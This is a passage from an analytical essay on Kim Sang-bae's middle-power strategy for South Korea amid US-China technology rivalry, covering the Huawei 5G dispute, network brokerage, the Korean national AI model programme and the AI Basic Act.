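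Kim worries that such measures will produce a "splinternet", an internet divided into an American and a Chinese part. In the pandemic chapter he thought this quite likely and expected smaller countries to end up in one part or the other. In the 2024 slides he only asks what would happen if the internet did split. A clean division also fits badly with platform geopolitics, in which both powers want the same third countries as customers. Those countries can use Chinese payment systems and American cloud services together until one power makes them stop.

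### Huawei and the choice for South Korea

Huawei held 28 per cent of the world market for telecommunications equipment in 2017, more than any other company. According to Kim, it sold 20 to 30 per cent below its competitors' prices and had become a leader in 5G mobile networks. In February 2018 the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency warned Americans not to use Huawei's products. A law passed that August barred the US government from buying from the company, and in December Canadian police arrested its finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at the request of the United States. Early in 2019 American diplomats began asking friendly countries to keep Huawei out of their 5G networks.

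The United States argued that Huawei's software might contain a back door, a hidden entrance through which data could leak. Huawei and the Chinese government replied that there was no objective evidence for this. Kim treats the exchange as a typical case of securitization, since both sides were arguing about a future threat that neither could prove or rule out. Washington had reason for concern even without finding a back door. Kweon and Kim point out in *Emerging 5G industry in South Korea amid the U.S.-China Trade Conflict* that 5G networks can carry live drone footage and help governments track missile launches.

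In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, so American companies needed a licence to sell to it. The policy was less strict in practice. Lee reports that the administration suspended export licences worth $119 billion in 2019, but that it granted temporary ones worth $87 billion over 2019 and 2020 because American chip companies were losing sales. In May 2020 the administration closed a larger gap in the policy by extending the restrictions to foreign companies that used American equipment or technology to make chips.

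That rule did more to change British policy than the diplomats had. In January 2020 Britain decided to let Huawei supply up to 35 per cent of its 5G network, outside the most sensitive parts. In July it told operators to stop buying from the company, and Lee attributes the reversal largely to the new American sanctions. Even a government that did not believe Huawei's equipment contained a back door had reason to worry that the company might run out of chips.

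Huawei's case illustrates both the blockade and the backlash. Its phone sales fell by 41 per cent in the last quarter of 2020, and it survived on its home market, which rose from 59 to 66 per cent of its sales in a year. Huawei had expected to lose access to Google's Android and had spent years developing its own operating system, HarmonyOS, which it presented in August 2019.

For South Korea, buying network equipment from Huawei became a diplomatic question. The country depends on the United States for its defence, but China is a larger export market. CSIS's *South Korea's Growing 5G Dilemma* notes that 27 per cent of South Korean exports went to China in 2018 and 12 per cent to the United States. China had also recently retaliated against South Korea for accepting THAAD, an American missile defence system, with a tourism boycott that reportedly cost South Korea $5.1 billion. In June 2019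 Chinese officials allegedly warned the big Korean chip makers, Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, not to block trade with Huawei.

The South Korean government kept a low profile. LG Uplus, the smallest of the three mobile operators, had already bought Huawei equipment for its 5G network. South Korea could less easily avoid a decision on chips. According to Moon and Yeon, the United States stopped semiconductor sales to Huawei in 2020 with the cooperation of South Korea and Taiwan. China and Hong Kong took almost 60 per cent of South Korea's chip exports in 2021, and Samsung made 40 per cent of its flash memory in Xi'an, China. Moon and Yeon call this position a "sandwich dilemma". The Korean companies were also using their earnings in China to pay for their new factories in the United States.

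### Who is ahead?

Chung-in Moon of Yonsei University and Wonho Yeon of the Korea Institute for International Economic Policy explain the same rivalry through "techno-statecraft", or how governments manage technology in the national interest. A government can promote, protect or acquire advanced technology, set technical standards, and use technology for foreign policy. Moon and Yeon attribute China's rise largely to state action. Chinese spending on research and development grew from $40 billion in 2000 to $564 billion in 2020, when the United States spent $664 billion.

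Moon and Yeon's account is easier to check than Kim's because it can be compared with government budgets and laws. Like Kim, they think American pressure strengthens China's drive for self-reliance. But they pay less attention to why people adopt one technology and refuse another, which standards and appeal help explain. They may also give the Chinese state too much credit. Kim's work on Japan found that state planning suited memory chips but failed in software. He could have asked which parts of AI resemble memory chips and which resemble software. That would have challenged techno-statecraft better than another list of dimensions.

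Kim does not say how much each of the three dimensions counts, so they cannot produce a single ranking. His 2024 slides use a scoreboard that the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, published in 2022. It covers only technology, sorting twelve fields, from drones to quantum computing, by whether China leads, the United States leads or the two are close. Standards can be measured to some extent, for example by Huawei's roughly one-third share of the patents essential to 5G. Kim offers no measure of appeal.

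The Huawei case suggests that the dimensions are unequal. Huawei had lower prices and a strong position in the standard, and many governments were reluctant to exclude it. American control over chipmaking technology was still enough to seriously damage the company and to change Britain's policy within six months.

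## What Kim says South Korea should do

Kim calls South Korea a middle power (중견국), a state too weak to set the international order alone but strong enough to influence it. Earlier studies explained middle powers' behaviour by their attributes, such as size, wealth or willingness to cooperate. Kim thinks this gives South Korea little guidance, because a country's opportunities also depend on its neighbours and their relations with each other.

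### How a broker gains influence

Kim relies on the sociologist Ronald Burt's idea that an actor gains influence by bridging a structural hole, or gap, between two groups. This actor, the broker, learns what both groups know and can decide what to pass on, when, and in return for what.

An invented network of five countries shows how this works. The United States talks to Britain, China talks to Pakistan, and South Korea talks to both the United States and China. There are no other contacts. A country on the American side can be paired with one on the Chinese side in four ways, and all four pairs connect only through South Korea, so it scores four on a standard measure called betweenness. That score can fall even if South Korea's economy, army and contacts stay the same. If Singapore also opens lines to Washington and Beijing, messages can take either of two equally short routes, and South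 Korea's score falls to two. If Washington and Beijing start talking directly, it falls to zero.

The US and Chinese governments already talk without Korean help. Xi Jinping visited Donald Trump at the White House in September 2026, about a month before the Seoul roundtable on South Korea's choices reported in *Korea must navigate US-China AI rivalry with strategic clarity* (Nam, 2026). Any hole that South Korea could fill must therefore be a problem such as incompatible technical systems, or rules that one camp will not accept from the other, rather than a lack of contact.

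Kim looked for such gaps in cyber security. His 2017 article *사이버 안보의 주변4망(網)과 한국* describes rivalry at three levels: between the United States and China in Northeast Asia, between Asia-Pacific and East Asian groupings in regional cooperation, and between Western and non-Western camps in global rule-making. South Korea has to find a position at each level.

Kim recommended three strategies for South Korea. Brokerage means connecting rival camps, and collection means gathering states with similar interests so that South Korea does not negotiate alone. Complement means filling gaps in rules that the great powers have designed, since a middle power cannot design the whole system. Kim presented this network approach mainly as theory, and he explained the conditions under which brokerage should work more thoroughly than he documented cases in which South Korea made it work.

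### Three gaps in AI

In his December 2024 slides, Kim adapted the strategies to AI. He proposed brokerage (중개외교) between closed and open AI ecosystems. Companies keep closed models on their own servers and sell access to them, while anyone can download, run and adapt an open model. He wanted Korean companies to look for opportunities between closed providers such as OpenAI and open ones such as Alibaba, and to build platforms for applying AI.

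Coalition diplomacy (연대외교) is meant to connect advanced and developing countries. Many governments want sovereign AI, meaning models, data and computing that they control, and many of their citizens speak languages that the large American and Chinese companies serve poorly. South Korea has experience building models for a language that few foreigners speak. Kim calls the diplomatic side of this "gathering one's own side" (내편 모으기), which is close to what he earlier called collection.

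Kim places norm diplomacy (규범외교) between Western and non-Western positions. South Korea would offer a model that balances regulation with innovation, help narrow the AI gap between rich and poor countries, and extend the discussion from AI security to "AI peace". He doesn't explain what AI peace would require. His practical suggestions include hosting international conferences.

South Korea had already tried this in cyber security. CFR's *South Korea's Difficult Path as a Middle Power in International Cyber Politics* lists the 2013 Seoul Conference on Cyberspace and a major meeting of the International Telecommunication Union in 2014. Hosting a conference gives a government some control over the agenda but much less over what its guests do afterwards. Relations between the great powers in cyberspace worsened in the same period. CFR does not blame South Korea for that, but finds it hard to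 identify what the diplomacy achieved.

### AI statecraft

Kim uses the term "AI statecraft" (AI 국가책략) to mean treating the industrial, security and diplomatic sides of AI as a single question. A large model trained on Korean data is a commercial product, but Kim also expects domestic AI to help South Korea build weapons and respond to cyber attacks and disinformation. He also wants the country to take an active part in writing international rules on AI ethics.

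Kim and Shin Seung-hyu generalized the idea in their 2026 article on digital statecraft, dividing it into three parts: reading the times (독시), self-strengthening (자강) and harnessing power (용세), by which they mean using networks of relations. For South Korea, this means understanding the geopolitics of AI, building up its own AI capabilities, and finding a new position in the US–China contest.

South Korea would begin self-strengthening with many assets. Kim says it is one of only four countries with their own search engine. It also has social networks and other platforms, data centres built for those platforms, a competitive chip industry and the skill to develop large AI models. He wrongly calls it the only country with a word processor in its own language besides Microsoft Word; China has WPS and Japan has Ichitaro. The list is still impressive for a country of about 50 million people.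 Kim ranks its AI technology sixth in the world, but notes that few Koreans used AI at the time and many specialists were moving abroad.

The government's plan of September 2024 counted on 65 trillion won of private investment in AI over four years. It aimed for 70 per cent of industry and 95 per cent of the public sector to use AI by 2030. Kim objects that a country cannot win the "game of scale" with its own models and platforms alone. At the roundtable, Lim Jong-in, a former presidential adviser on cyber security, roughly estimated that the United States has 50 per cent of the world's capacity to develop frontier models, China 40 per cent, and all other countries together 10 per cent.

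The publisher's summary of the 2025 volume, *Artificial Intelligence and the Transformation of International Politics*, sets out three choices for South Korea. The country must decide whether to try to lead in AI or specialise in a niche, whether to choose closed or open ecosystems, and whether to only debate the principles of AI security or also help write global ethical standards. The summary recommends a flexible "Korean strategy" that takes ideas from both powers as circumstances require. That is sensible but doesn't help a ministry with a limited budget decide between a frontier model and a niche. Lee Soo-yeon's chapter is more definite. It argues that South Korea lacks the scale to set up its own system of AI governance from the outset, so it should work within the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began, and gradually increase its influence there.

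Kim used to call such technologies the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", a phrase popularized in 2016 by Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum. In his December 2023 article, Kim extended platform geopolitics to world politics in "the age of the Fourth Industrial Revolution". A year later he used the phrase only as a label for the fields in which the United States and China compete, and "AI transformation" had become his main term. His argument about South Korea does not depend on whether a fourth industrial revolution has really happened.

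### The national AI model

The South Korean government launched its main sovereign AI programme in mid-2025, after Kim's 2024 talk, and the programme follows his advice on self-strengthening fairly closely. *Governing AI in the Shadow of Giants*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment (Draudt-Véjares and Lee 2026), reports that a qualifying model must be Korean in design and trained from scratch, not adapted from a foreign one. The target is at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models.

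The government chose five teams and began eliminating them. Naver, which runs the country's main search engine, had led the Korean discussion of sovereign AI since 2021. The government eliminated it because its model processed images with a vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen.

This decision exposes a conflict in Kim's strategy between brokerage and self-reliance. A Korean company that combines an open Chinese component with its own work is doing something close to the brokerage he recommends, but the programme penalised a company for this under its self-reliance test. A government can pursue both aims through different companies, but a single model can hardly satisfy both.

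By August 2026 three teams remained, as Lee Gyu-lee (2026) reported in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*. The start-up Motif was eliminated, although its model had scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used benchmark, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. Motif objected and asked for the detailed scores, according to Lee's *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (2026). The ministry defended its weighting, which included other factors besides benchmarks.

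The remaining teams' plans support Kim's view of scale and, to a small degree, his idea of a coalition. Ahn and Seo (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지* ("LG, SKT and Upstage Pass the Second Gate"), quote LG's Lim Woo-hyung as saying that small models alone cannot close the gap with global companies. Upstage plans to add other Asian languages. That would give South Korea something to offer its neighbours, but those countries can also adapt a free Chinese model themselves.

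In August the government still intended to pick two finalists at the end of the year, according to Herald Economy's *'국가대표 AI' LG·SK텔레콤·업스테이지 '통과'* (2026) ("LG, SK Telecom and Upstage Pass"). Six weeks later it was reviewing whether to hold the final evaluation and considering a separate project for a frontier model. Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*, reports that science minister Bae Kyung-hoon wanted to continue the programme while pursuing frontier AI. His ministry had not decided to end the programme.

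The best recent argument for the programme comes from US export controls. Im (2026), in *What are the minimum requirements for sovereign AI?*, points out that Anthropic suspended two of its top models in June 2026 after the US government put export controls on them. The controls were brief, but they showed that foreign customers can lose a service overnight. Im concludes that South Korea must control the AI it uses in core areas such as defence and finance. This aim is more modest than matching 95 per cent of the frontier, and probably more useful.

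A Korean model would remove only part of the dependence. Jang argues in *Exporting Autonomy, Importing Dependency* that talk of sovereign AI often hides a deep reliance on American companies such as Nvidia. South Korea is an example. In October 2025 Nvidia's chief executive promised the country 260,000 of the company's latest processors by 2030, and Washington could restrict those too.

### The AI Basic Act

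In his 2024 talk, Kim asked in general terms for a balance between regulation and innovation. South Korea's parliament later passed the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026 and is the world's second comprehensive AI law after the European Union's. It promotes the industry, requires safety measures for high-risk AI and sets transparency rules.

According to the publisher's summary of the 2025 volume, South Korean policy leans too far towards regulation. In practice the government has been lenient. Shim Jae-min (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* ("Korea's AI Basic Act, a Reference Case for Global Regulation"), describes a first year of guidance instead of penalties. Amazon's cloud division, which has an obvious interest in light enforcement, praised this approach. But Jeon Chang-bae, who chairs a Korean association for AI ethics, also told the news site Pressian in December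 2026 that South Korea regulates AI less than the United States or China does. He regards this as a fault and wants a central body responsible for safety.

Companies have complained more about uncertainty. In July 2026, when an amendment came into force that asks public bodies to consider AI products first, the business newspaper Edaily reported doubts in industry about which systems count as "high-impact". The doubts remained in November. Kim Dong-won (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* ("How Far Does High-Impact AI Extend?"), reports the lawyer Kang Ji-won's criticism that the law does not make clear who has which duties and provides too little for liability and compensation when an AI system acts by itself and causes an accident.

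The Act doesn't cover defence and national security. According to Kim Dong-won's *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선* (2026) ("AI Legislation to Put Amendments First"), the National AI Strategy Committee decided on 6 November to amend existing laws before writing new ones, but to seek a separate law for defence and national security. Separate laws make sense because a commercial regulator cannot easily supervise weapons. But no single law then provides the joined policy that Kim Sang-bae calls AI statecraft, so it has to come from the committee or the president's office.

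The Act could do more for Kim's norm diplomacy than another conference would. IGCC, the University of California's institute on global conflict and cooperation, observes that South Korea's rules in practice apply to every frontier developer, because all of them serve Korean users. The European Union influences companies abroad in a similar way, though South Korea's market is much smaller. But other governments are unlikely to copy the Korean rules as long as companies in Seoul cannot tell which systems the rules apply to.

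### What is left to broker

In 2024 a Korean company could build on open AI models without depending on China, because Meta's open models were American. Now the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so a company choosing between the open and closed ecosystems is often also choosing between China and the United States, South Korea's military ally.

Companies also need no intermediary to get open models. Once Alibaba publishes one, a company in Jakarta or Chicago can download it. In the five-country network, this direct link reduces South Korea's score to zero.

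Korean companies can still adapt models to particular languages and factories, which seems to be what Kim meant by a platform for applied AI. Speakers at the October roundtable named manufacturing and industrial expertise as South Korean strengths. One of them, the legislator Lee Jun-seok, warned against excluding China, because Chinese models are far cheaper to run. Adapting models has commercial value, but it depends more on Korean engineers' knowledge than on a gap between two groups.

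The strategy also depends on American consent. Kim Sung-han, a former national security adviser, told the same roundtable that South Korea can cooperate with China outside the most sensitive technologies, but needs to consult Washington to avoid violating US export controls. Nam sums up the experts' preference as deeper strategic ties with the United States and cooperation with China on consumer AI. This approach divides AI cooperation between the two powers, leaving South Korea little role in connecting them.

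*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran 2026) makes a better case for brokerage by looking at trust. Even developers cannot fully explain how their models reach a result, and the United States and China cannot verify each other's systems or promises. Authority therefore moves to whoever can credibly test, audit and certify AI systems. Tran argues that capable middle powers can do this and translate between rival systems of rules. Downloading a model does not solve the problem of trust, because the user still doesn't know whether it is safe.

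Certification would suit South Korea's technical skills and fits Kim's norm diplomacy better than his original idea of brokerage. Washington and Beijing would have to accept the certificates, and Tran's other cases, Singapore and India, could offer the same service. Singapore may find it easier because it has no mutual defence treaty with either power.

### An American ally as a broker

CFR argues that South Korea's reliance on American protection against North Korea affects how independent it appears. Seoul has sometimes departed from American positions. In 2012 it did not join the United States in rejecting new international telecommunication rules, and by 2015 it had not ratified the American-backed Budapest Convention on cybercrime. CFR found that neither decision improved its standing with China, Russia or Iran. American analysts often make it harder for South Korea to claim neutrality.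 *The Republic of Korea Is a Key Partner for the United States*, a RAND paper (Harold, 2025), treats the country as a partner in AI competition against China.

Kim's theory allows a partial reply, because a broker need not be neutral. The sociologists Roger Gould and Roberto Fernandez distinguished a liaison, who belongs to neither group, from a representative, who belongs to one and deals with the other on its behalf. South Korea could represent the American camp if China found Seoul easier to deal with than Washington. According to a commentary in The Korea Times, middle powers can also bring governments together without appearing to seek dominance. But China has to want South Korea as a broker, and its retaliation over the THAAD missile defence system suggests that it sees South Korea's alliance more as a problem than a convenience.

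In their Carnegie study, Draudt-Véjares and Lee describe a different route to influence, in which Seoul has aligned itself with Washington and uses that alignment as leverage. Samsung and SK Hynix supply high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need, and few companies can replace them. In October 2025 the two governments agreed to cooperate on AI from hardware to standards. Draudt-Véjares and Lee also warn that the United States might withdraw from the region or demand more for its support, which could leave South Korea without a reliable partner or trapped in American systems.

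This explains South Korean behaviour since 2025 better than brokerage does. It also gives more weight to resource power, because the leverage comes from factories and would remain even if Washington and Beijing dealt with each other directly. Kim's wider concept of network power can include an indispensable supplier, but he does not discuss one in his three forms of AI diplomacy.

Neither CFR nor Carnegie names Kim, so their objections apply to South Korean middle-power diplomacy in general. Lee Seung-ju, the Carnegie co-author, also wrote the 2025 volume's chapter on platforms, but he does not present the Carnegie study as a reply to Kim. Kim's strategy has received little visible attention in the international literature. Seoul National University's repository lists no citations of the 2017 cyber article in Web of Science or Scopus, though both databases have limited coverage of Korean-language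 journals.

### Kim's own objection

Kim himself has made the most direct criticism of the approach. In the December 2023 article, he wrote that South Korea's middle-power strategy had for more than a decade assumed the cooperative conditions of globalisation, in which the country could look for niches and coalitions. In his view, world politics had since become more hostile and inward-looking, so he replaced the network with the platform.

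When two platforms stop working together, the gap between them grows and brokerage becomes more valuable. But each platform's owner can also punish members who act as brokers, as the United States does through export controls. Kim did not say which effect is stronger. He urged the government and industry to study platform strategies and look beyond the domestic market.

A year later he again recommended brokerage, coalitions and norms, this time alongside self-strengthening. Self-strengthening partly answers his own objection, because a country with its own models and chips is less vulnerable if a great power cuts it off. He did not explain why niches and coalitions should work again in the conditions he had described in 2023. Coalitions may be the easiest of his recommendations to defend, because countries outside both platforms have reason to cooperate when the platforms close. Brokerage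 works only if the owners of both platforms tolerate it, and Kim has not named a case in AI where they have.
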